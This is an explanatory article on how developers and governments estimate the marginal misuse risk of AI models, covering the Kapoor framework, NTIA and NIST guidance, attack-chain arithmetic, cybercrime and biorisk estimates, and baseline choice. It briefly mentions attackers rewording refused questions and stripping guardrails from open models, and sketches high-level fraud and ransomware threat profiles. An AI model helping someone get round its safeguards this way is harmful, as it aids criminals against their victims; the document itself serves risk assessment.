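# Measuring the marginal risk of AI misuse

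## What marginal misuse risk is and where the idea came from

Marginal misuse risk is the harm that people could do with an artificial intelligence (AI) model beyond what they can already do without it. Developers and governments try to estimate it when they decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. Because the estimate is a comparison, it requires evidence about what people can do without the model as well as evidence about how the model behaves.

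Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and the chatbot answers correctly. A person could use the answer to hurt somebody, but the chatbot has not necessarily made anyone more dangerous. The same person could have found the answer in a few minutes in a chemistry book at the public library or on the bottles' warning labels.

A chatbot may still add risk when the same information is in a library. The person might never have gone to the library, or might have given up at the second chapter. The chatbot might also answer follow-up questions and find the mistake in a failed attempt, which a book cannot do. To judge the added risk, one would want to know whether lacking the information was what held the person back, what other materials and skills the plan requires, whether the chatbot helps with those too, how many people with bad intentions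 would ask, and whether anything later would stop them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for AI developers, states more generally that harm to the public often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Controls on physical materials may matter far more than what a model can explain.

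Misuse risk, in the sense the institute gave it, is the probability that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, combined with the size of that harm. The baseline is the set of tools, information and help that an attacker is assumed to have without the model: search engines, ordinary software, older models, other people. Marginal risk is then a subtraction:

marginal risk = misuse risk with the model available − misuse risk without it

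"Marginal" here means additional, not small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If a new model raises the chance to 2 in 1,000, the marginal risk is another 10 expected deaths a year, so the model has doubled the risk. Now suppose that a kind of fraud already costs its victims $10 billion a year and the same model raises the losses by 1 percent. The increase is proportionally small, but it adds $100 million a year in losses. Marginal risk can also be negative, because defenders use models too.

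Uplift is how much a model improves what a person can do, measured against the baseline. Researchers can test it in an experiment, but it is only one part of marginal risk. A model might give beginners a lot of uplift on one step of a plan, yet the marginal risk stays low if nearly all of them fail at the next step. A slight uplift to each of a hundred thousand working fraudsters could add up to a lot of harm.

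Developers then try to reduce the risk with safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who holds an account, and monitoring use. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. In the cleaning-products case, a refusal would be a safeguard, and the chance that the person gets round it by rewording the question would be part of the residual risk. A decision about release needs to consider both marginal and residual risk, by asking how much harm the model adds to the world as it is, given how well its safeguards actually work.

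### The argument over open models

The framework came out of a dispute about open-weight models. Anyone can download, change and run the weights of these models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and nobody can recall them. By 2023 several researchers were warning that such models would help people make weapons, run scams and spread disinformation, while others pointed to the benefits for science and competition. The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments. Gopal and colleagues had shown in 2023 that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues replied, in effect, that the same information was on the public internet. Both claims were true, but policymakers could not learn from them how much risk the models added.

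Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, used that exchange to show what was missing. (A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and usable for many purposes.) The 25 authors came from universities and civil society groups, and also from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, organisations that release or host open models and so had a stake in the answer. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security, where analysts write down who might attack a system and how before they argue about what to fix. A full analysis of one kind of misuse, they proposed, has six parts:

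1. Threat identification: what the misuse is, who would commit it, with what resources and in what manner.
2. Existing risk: how much of this harm happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. Existing defences: the technical measures and laws that already hold it back.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: what open models add, given the existing risk and the existing defences.
5. Ease of defence: how readily people could strengthen the defences against whatever is new.
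6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what the analysis takes for granted about attackers, defenders and the progress of the technology.

The group then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies on targeted phishing, cyberattack, disinformation and biological weapons lacked the fourth part altogether. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that an incomplete study may be sound within its scope but cannot by itself show that open models have raised the risk to society.

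The framework did not always produce results that favoured the models. The paper also applied it to digitally altered intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of a real person made without their consent. The people who make these pictures are mostly individuals or online groups, and they target both acquaintances and public figures. The existing risk was high because people had used Photoshop to make such pictures for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women before the newer models arrived. Social media platforms could defend against this by taking images down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated removals between them, but the software itself ran on ordinary consumer devices and had spread widely.

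Open models still added to the risk. A user could train one further on pictures of a specific person and share the altered model, which people with no image-editing skill could then use. Developers of closed models could put guardrails on their image generators, but users could easily remove them from an open model. Kapoor and colleagues also had evidence of real incidents, which few analyses of misuse had. On the fifth part, they were pessimistic about stopping the general models, some of which ran on a phone, and more hopeful about cracking down on the specially altered versions and on the distribution of the images. The uncertainties they listed were mostly discouraging, since models already released would go on working whatever safeguards future ones had. They concluded that the marginal risk was considerable, even though people could already make such images with Photoshop.

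In a second case, software that searches other software for security flaws, the same authors judged the marginal risk of open models to be low because attackers already had automated tools for the job and defenders could run the new models on their own code. That judgment, made in February 2024, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in the models would not sharply favour attackers. The sixth part of the framework is useful here because later readers can check whether these conditions still hold.

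Kapoor and colleagues named several limits of the framework. It provides no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit or against the downsides of keeping a model closed, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to release a model. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It can show that a model developer and a social media platform ought to act together, but it cannot make them do so.

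### The US government takes it up

President Biden asked the Department of Commerce for a report on open-weight models in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. "Dual-use" is the order's term for foundation models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health and safety. The public comments NTIA had invited generally favoured a marginal analysis. Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology asked for one, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited Kapoor and colleagues.

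NTIA's *Background*, the opening chapter of its report, counts a risk as marginal only if it meets all three of these conditions. It must differ in size between models with open weights and models without. It must be greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. And it must come from models released in the future, beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public, because no policy can recall those weights. If a closed chatbot and an open model help a criminal equally, the open model adds no marginal risk under this definition, however much risk the two create together.

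NTIA compared open models with alternatives to avoid rules for open models that were unduly stricter than those for alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit. That comparison makes sense for an agency deciding whether to restrict open weights, but it would be a poor guide to whether AI as such has made people less safe. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

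Timing is a harder problem, which NTIA also acknowledged. Researchers mostly study models that are already public. Their findings establish a baseline but are of little help in predicting what a future release will add, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the model has been released. The developer of a closed model can still respond then, but copies of an open model can't be recalled. The French company Mistral, for example, published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Requiring proof of marginal risk before acting therefore means that some proof will come too late, while acting without it may restrict models that would have added no risk. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights at that point, but to collect and evaluate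 evidence continuously and preserve the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

### NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extended the idea beyond open models. The institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published these voluntary guidelines as NIST AI 800-1, with a first draft in July 2024 and a much longer second draft in January 2025. They cover deliberate harm to public safety, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery made without consent, but not accidents or small specialised models. The scope section of the second draft limits the whole document to the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces.

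The institute's comparison differs from NTIA's. The institute wanted each developer, open or closed, to compare its own model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models. Researchers still disagree about which baseline is right, and the choice can change the result substantially.

The second draft sets developers seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage it.
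3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of each deployment.
5. Mitigate that risk before deployment.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft. According to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute responded by adding three appendices, one on evaluation methods and two applying the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks. It also stressed marginal risk throughout, made the advice usable by developers of open models, and added material for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and model-hosting platforms.

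The institute described the work as an iterative process, although its numbered objectives read like a sequence with release near the end. Its account of the difficulties explains why one test before release would not be enough. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so developers have to correct their first estimate as they measure. The measurements are also unreliable, since a model that looks dangerous on a simple test may turn out not to be in more realistic conditions. New safeguards require new attempts to break them. After release, attackers keep learning how to get around the safeguards and extend the model with other tools.

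A model's marginal risk can change even when the model stays the same, because marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it, either of which can shift. For example, it changes if a rival releases a comparable model or laboratories tighten their controls on materials.

The second draft sets no figure or rule for how much marginal risk is too much. The institute left that to each organisation's own risk tolerance. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the iterative approach and put risk thresholds first among five changes it wanted in the final document.

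No final version has been published. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and that June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's work still showed the second draft as the latest document under that number. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* recorded the consultation as still being processed, with no later step. The most complete official American account of how to manage marginal misuse risk is therefore still a draft.

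The centre has since turned to narrower documents on measurement. One draft, which NIST presented in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The latest draft is about measuring uplift, which bears directly on marginal risk. NIST announced it on 24 November 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and the centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Hendrix (2026) explained in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred replacement for the term "AI". The centre has changed its name to match and appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

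## Setting out the routes to harm and estimating the added risk

Uplift in a test becomes evidence about risk only once someone has worked out how that uplift would lead to harm. Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that any confident answer about AI and biological weapons requires both a sound account of how a model could add to the risk and a robust way of testing it. The account has to come first because it determines what is worth testing.

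### Writing a threat profile

Developers and governments usually write such an account as a threat profile. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to list these profiles before training a model. Its profiles have four parts: who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks that leads to the harm, how much the model's expected abilities matter for each task, and the harm itself.

Invoice fraud makes a simple example. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, described an amateur criminal who works alone, has several days and up to $1,000 to spend, and wants a small company to pay a genuine bill into the wrong account. People do commit this crime. One man redirected about $470,000 by posing as a construction company's employee. A rough profile might look like this:

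| Step | What holds the attacker back | Where a model could help |
|---|---|---|
| Learn who pays whom | Hours of reading for each target | Gathering and sorting public information |
| Gain access to the company's email | Employees distrust clumsy messages | Writing fluent, personal messages |
| Pass off a false invoice as real | An accounts clerk may notice something odd | Matching the usual style |
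| Collect the money and keep it | Bank checks, police, the need for an account | Little direct help |

The bottom row could determine how much risk the model adds. If amateurs already write passable messages and mostly fail when they try to get the money out, better messages will produce more attempts but not many more thefts. If clumsy messages usually give them away, the same model could add a lot of risk. An assessor would therefore want to know at which step these attackers fail now.

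One capability can require several attacker profiles, because a criminal gang and a state might both use a model that finds flaws in software, but for different purposes and with different resources. For chemical and biological weapons, the institute separated states, which often have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise or money. It suggested asking about each attacker's laboratory experience, time, access to materials, and skill at getting useful work out of a model, including by defeating its safeguards.

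The institute also sorted the barriers into technical and operational ones. Technical barriers are scientific problems, including acquiring the hands-on knowledge that people normally learn from a teacher. Operational barriers are the practical problems of getting premises, equipment and money, and of buying from suppliers who check their customers. A model can explain a procedure much more easily than it can provide a laboratory, although it might suggest a substitute for something the attacker can't get.

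Motivational barriers, which are easier to overlook, include the fear of getting caught, moral revulsion, and the belief that the plan is too difficult to try. A model could weaken that belief by making a complicated process look manageable, even if its practical help is poor. It could also reduce the need for collaborators, any of whom might reveal the plan.

Developers know their own models well but usually know little about terrorists, while governments hold intelligence that they can't publish. The institute therefore wanted the two to work together. It also thought detailed profiles were necessary mainly where a model might offer attackers more than they can already get. In other cases, comparing the model with a similar one already in use may be enough.

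### Multiplying the steps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has to get through four steps and has a 50%, 20%, 10% and 50% chance at each, given success at the steps before. The chance of completing the attack is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

A model that doubles the chance of success at the second step, from 20% to 40%, doubles the total to 1%. A more skilled attacker who already gets through the second step 98% of the time, but is otherwise the same, starts at a total of 2.45%. Perfect help with that step would raise the total only to 2.5%, so the model adds almost no risk, even though this attacker is more dangerous than the first.

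Raising one step's chance of success from *p* to *q* multiplies the total by *q/p*. At most, a model could make the first attacker certain to succeed at the second step, which would multiply the total by five, to 2.5%. The total can't go higher while the third step still fails nine times in ten. If the third step succeeded only once in a thousand tries, the same help would raise the total from 0.005% to 0.025%. That is still a fivefold increase, but the absolute gain is a hundredth as large.

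Something similar may explain two findings about biology that look inconsistent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that beginners with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, described a laboratory trial in which access to LLMs gave beginners no statistically significant advantage. The tasks and participants differed, so the contrast proves little by itself, but a large gain on computer-based tasks could easily shrink in laboratory work.

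Lowering two barriers at once adds more risk than the sum of lowering each alone. In the first example, doubling either the second or the third step alone adds half a percentage point, but doubling both adds one and a half points, bringing the total to 2%. Many of the specialists interviewed by Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, compared the defences against bioterrorism to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes. A developer who tests capabilities one at a time and adds up the results would miss the risk that comes from combining them.

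The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who can make a hundred independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 1% the chance is about 63%. A low success rate is good protection against an attacker who risks arrest or uses up scarce materials each time, but much weaker protection against one who can automate the attempts and ignore the failures.

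### Frequent crimes and rare disasters

Chains are hard to use for crimes that happen thousands of times a year, because nobody can estimate the chance of every attack. For these crimes, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested starting from the current annual harm, including indirect losses such as downtime and the cost of defences, and estimating how much the model would increase it.

In its worked example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's operating time. Each attack then needs 80% as much time as before, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1.25 times the baseline, so the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline. For a crime that costs its victims $400 million a year (an invented figure), that is another $100 million a year. The calculation assumes that attackers spend all the time they save on more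 attacks, and that the extra attacks succeed as often as the old ones.

Automation is one of three channels that the institute described. Attainment means a higher chance that each attack succeeds, perhaps because the attacker can use a more sophisticated technique. Accessibility means that more people can carry out the attack at all. Since total harm depends on the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, and the share of attempts that succeed, the three effects multiply. Keep the 1.25 for automation, and suppose, again with invented figures, that the model also raises the success rate from 4% to 5%, a factor of 1.25, and the number of attackers from 100 to 110, a factor of 1.1. Then

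1.25 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.72,

so the marginal risk is 0.72 times the baseline, or nearly $290 million a year. Adding the three increases separately would have given 0.60.

For a single catastrophic event, which has no annual total to scale up, the institute's formula multiplies the impact by the increase in likelihood. In the earlier example, an attack that would kill 10,000 people came to 10 more expected deaths a year. That figure is an average over many years, almost all of which would bring no deaths, while a rare one would bring 10,000. Murray and colleagues noted that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount. A developer could reasonably take more care over such an attack than over a frequent crime with the same expected harm.

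### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The most common error with chains of steps is to multiply average success rates as though the steps were independent. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who passes each of two steps 90% of the time, and the rest are beginners who pass each step 10% of the time. On average, 18% of attackers pass each step, and 0.18 × 0.18 is about 3%. But 9% of attackers actually pass both, because the experts who pass one step tend to pass the other. The correct calculation multiplies the 18% who pass the first step by the share of them who also pass the second, which is 50%. Using separate profiles for experts and beginners would also avoid this error, and would show whom the model helps.

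Scaling harm in proportion to the number of attacks can overstate or understate the added risk. Attackers presumably go for the easiest victims first, so the additional victims may be harder to rob. If the 25 extra attacks in NIST's example succeed half as often as the first hundred, automation raises the harm by 12.5% instead of 25%. But cheaper attacks might also attract people who had not thought the crime worthwhile, or make it profitable to target small victims whom skilled criminals now ignore. NIST acknowledged both effects and advised assessors to work out the likely direction of the error and correct for it.

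Defenders also respond. If companies improve their filters and cut the success rate by a fifth, the gain from automation disappears, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. How quickly they would do this is a separate guess, and an estimate that leaves out their response applies only until they catch up.

Scaling fails when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues gave the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If no amateurs do this today, no multiplier will produce a positive number. The assessor has to estimate how many would try, with no past cases as a guide.

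### Nine models of cybercrime

Murray and colleagues applied this arithmetic in December 2025. The group, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each model they multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. The first three correspond to the institute's accessibility, automation and attainment.

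Their published example is ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) aimed at small and medium-sized firms. The attackers are gangs of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. For a world in which AI gives them negligible help, the group estimated

10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 0.064 is itself the product of a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before. To check whether the estimate was plausible, the group calculated what the gangs would earn. If everyone in the trade earned about as much, ransom payments worldwide would total roughly $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. The similarity is encouraging, but the comparison tests only the ransoms, and most of the estimated damage is the victims' recovery costs.

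The group then estimated how AI would change each factor. It used two sets of test tasks, one of security puzzles and the other of real software flaws, and asked nine cybersecurity experts what would happen to each factor if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert.

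That was too much work to repeat for all nine scenarios, so for the other eight the group simulated experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, answer as five different security specialists. A computer then drew values at random from the stated ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the group could compare them. Their estimates of the probability of success at individual steps differed by only 6% on average. The simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of gangs, by as much as 70%. These gaps compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger, in places more than ten times as large.

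Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because the prompts specified that it could solve the easier ones too. The close match on probabilities is also less reassuring than it looks, because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far estimates can differ. The number of attackers has no such limit.

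With the AI systems of October 2025, risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine models. The amateur invoice fraudster gained the most, and no single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios. Risk fell in the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off its long upper tail and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall therefore comes from the narrower ranges rather than from AI hindering attackers.

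The group assumed that attackers had full use of the AI, with no effective safeguards, so the results describe marginal risk before safeguards, not residual risk. It left out responses by defenders and treated every step as a complete success or a complete failure. It advised against using the exact numbers for decisions but suggested that comparisons between scenarios could help set priorities. Those comparisons also deserve some caution, because eight of the nine rankings are based on simulated judgement that the group had compared with human judgement only once.

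### Forecasts of epidemic risk

Unlike cybercrime, deliberately started epidemics have left hardly any record of past losses, so researchers have mostly had to ask people what they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that estimate would change if AI reached particular levels of ability by early 2026.

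The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The experts expected two safeguards together to remove most of the added risk, bringing the median back down to 0.4%. One was to keep the most capable models closed and harder to trick into harmful answers, and the other was to require makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

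Righetti approached a similar question differently, using a six-factor model of attacks by one person or a very small group. The factors are the number of people with a given background, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti assumed an AI system that taught laboratory skills to many more science graduates and helped to plan an attack. In the model, the number of people able to carry out an attack rose from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic reached only about 1%. The chance stayed low largely because Righetti assumed that fewer than one capable person in a million would try each year. Six specialists and five superforecasters then gave their own estimates.

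| Estimate | Event | Annual chance before | Annual chance with the assumed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti (90% range) | Epidemic from a lone attacker or tiny group, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers, medians (90% range) | As above | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

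The medians are surprisingly close, given the different methods and somewhat different events. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent measurements would be, because the people answering such questions read the same literature and Righetti's reviewers had seen his model.

The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% is also not exactly a marginal risk. The experts forecast the 0.3% for 2028 without being told to assume anything about AI, so it already includes whatever they expected AI to do by then. They also gave a slightly higher figure for AI that scored well on a test than for AI that let half of all non-experts make influenza, which is odd because the second sounds much more serious. The gap may be noise, but it suggests that the experts were not distinguishing very finely between alarming scenarios.

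Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implied that the experts should now put the risk at about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters for the study that Parry and colleagues reported, the median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the panels differed and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, they are a reason to be wary of statements of the form "if AI passes this test, the risk will be that high", because people may revise their view of the test instead of their estimate of the risk.

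The forecasts in the second survey also varied widely around the median. The middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold spread. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median prediction was that 12% of beginners would complete the three main tasks with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least. After learning the results, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate for an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

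Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without. This fivefold uplift raised the median outbreak forecast from 0.3% to 0.7%. That increase would be consistent with a third of the original risk coming from people whose chances rose fivefold, while the rest of the risk stayed the same (0.1% × 5 + 0.2% = 0.7%). The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the unchanged part could well be the risk of accidental releases from laboratories, which the question covered as well as attacks.

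### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics have good grounds for calling such estimates falsely precise. When an estimate multiplies six factors, each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the product is uncertain by a factor of about fifteen if the errors are independent, and by far more if they all lean the same way. Righetti reviewed a long dispute over whether this kind of calculation suits terrorism at all, in which analysts of nuclear terrorism had reached vastly different conclusions from similar models. Analysts can't settle such disputes quickly by waiting to see what happens, because a forecaster who puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year and one who puts it at 0.03% should both expect to see none in the next twenty years.

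The answers also depend on which harms the question asks people to picture. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale, and the researchers conceded that respondents may have had different harms in mind. They described the figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The survey covered the total harm from AI and made no comparison with the tools people already have, so it can't be used to estimate marginal risk.

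A decision about safeguards implies an estimate of the added risk, even if nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion, which is a low figure for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. A developer who weighs expected costs and declines the safeguard is acting as though it would lower the annual chance of the disaster by less than 0.05 percentage points. Calling the risk "low" conceals that judgement and makes it hard to dispute. Murray and colleagues gave a similar reason for publishing their own shaky figures, which was that experts can then pinpoint where they disagree.

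The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it also shows how precise an estimate must be to support a decision. In the epidemic estimates, the median increases are 0.5, 0.85 and 1.2 percentage points. All are at least ten times the break-even point for the $50 million safeguard, so a developer whose model had the assumed abilities could buy it without deciding which estimate to believe. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, the break-even point would be one percentage point, and two of the medians would fall below it and one above. A fourth survey would probably not help much then, and the developer would do better to re-examine the factors that change the total most, such as how many people would try.

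## Choosing what to compare the model with

To estimate marginal risk, an assessor has to decide what attackers would use if they did not have the model. The options include no digital help, web search, specialised software, older closed models, open-weight models and hired experts. Each suits a different question, and an assessor who picks the wrong one can end up with a precise estimate that does not answer the relevant question.

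### The possible baselines

Comparing people who use the model with people who have no digital help measures how far digital technology as a whole has lowered a barrier. That could be useful to a lawmaker reviewing controls that predate the internet. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, because hardly any attacker works without a search engine, and the comparison attributes to the model all the help a search engine already provides.

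Web search is the natural baseline for testing whether AI adds anything to public information. Kapoor and colleagues used it as their example of existing technology, and many experimenters give it to their control groups. But this baseline can make the risk added by a new model look too small or too large. Search engines now often display AI-written answers above the links, so control groups may be getting help from a language model, which hides part of what AI adds. Most attackers can also use a chatbot already, so comparing a new model with plain search credits it with help they already had.

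Comparing a general-purpose model with specialised software, such as vulnerability scanners and photo editors, shows whether the model is better than existing tools. This comparison is misleading when few attackers can use those tools. For example, only people who knew how to edit photographs could make fake intimate images with Photoshop. If a model can also run the software and interpret the results, it is more informative to compare the software alone with the software and the model together.

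An older closed model is a sensible baseline for deciding whether an upgrade needs new safeguards, but the comparison has to include the safeguards on both models. If testers switch off refusals in both and find similar abilities, they still haven't compared the new model with what attackers already had, because attackers never had the old model without its refusals. If the older model is the developer's own, its risk also cannot be treated as fixed, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. The developer should not be able to use one release to justify the next.

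Comparing the new model with existing open-weight models tests only whether holding it back would deprive attackers of anything. Open-weight models are the most dependable AI baseline because nobody can recall them and the developer normally can't see how people use them. But an attacker still has to know that a suitable model exists, get the hardware and make it work, so equal test scores don't show that as many people would use one model as the other. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI compared them with existing open-weight models.

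Comparing a model with a hired expert shows whether the model can replace scarce human skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, uses this comparison for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison can understate the risk from a small group. A specialist may cost too much, refuse, or call the police, so a model that is much worse than a specialist could still be the best help the group can get.

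### One model, six answers

In the earlier example of amateur invoice fraud, suppose that 12% of amateurs who use a new model get at least one false invoice paid within a month. This figure is invented.

| What the amateur would use instead | Success rate with it | Apparent effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No digital help | 1% | 12 times the success rate |
| Web search | 4% | 3 times |
| Ready-made phishing software | 6% | 2 times |
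| An older closed model | 10% | 1.2 times |
| An open-weight model | 11% | 1.09 times |
| A hired professional | 30% | 0.4 times |

An estimate of marginal risk should account for the different things amateurs might use if they didn't have the model. A developer could truthfully say that its model raises an amateur's chances of success by one percentage point over free software, and a critic could truthfully say that it triples them. Both claims assume that every amateur would otherwise use the same thing, so neither is an estimate of the marginal risk.

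Suppose instead that, without the new model, 70% of these amateurs would use web search, 25% would download the open-weight model and 5% would hire a professional. Their average success rate would be

0.70 × 4% + 0.25 × 11% + 0.05 × 30% = 7.05%.

If everyone except the people hiring professionals switches to the new model, the average becomes

0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 30% = 12.9%.

The model adds almost six percentage points, much more than the developer announced but less than the critic feared. Most of the increase comes from people who could have downloaded a nearly equal model but would not have. In this case, the result depends more on what attackers would use than on what is available to them.

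Developers rarely have good evidence about that. The Center for Democracy & Technology, commenting on the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, urged developers to consult independent experts, including social scientists, when writing threat profiles. It argued that information about how rogue actors are likely to behave is as relevant as technical information about the model. Developers can't get the weights in the calculation above (70%, 25% and 5%) by testing the model, because those weights describe how such actors are likely to behave.

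### When the baseline moves

Even a well-chosen baseline can become a problem if the assessor updates it after every release. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 20% over the one before. Five releases then give

1.2⁵ = 2.49 times the original risk.

If each of five successive models raises the risk of misuse by 20%, a company that compares each model only with its predecessor would report a 20% increase five times. A policy requiring stronger safeguards for any increase above 50% would never apply. If the company instead compared each model with the risk before the first release, the policy would apply at the third model, when the increase reaches 73%.

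Imprecise tests make this worse. A study may well be too small to distinguish a 20% increase in risk from no increase, so the assessor may report no significant difference from existing models. After five such reports in a row, risk could have more than doubled.

If the earlier models are open-weight, their risk will remain whatever the developer does next, and each 20% figure correctly measures the risk that one more release would add. NTIA deliberately considered only this added risk, excluding the risk from models whose weights were already public. But a series of small increases is not evidence that the total risk has stayed small.

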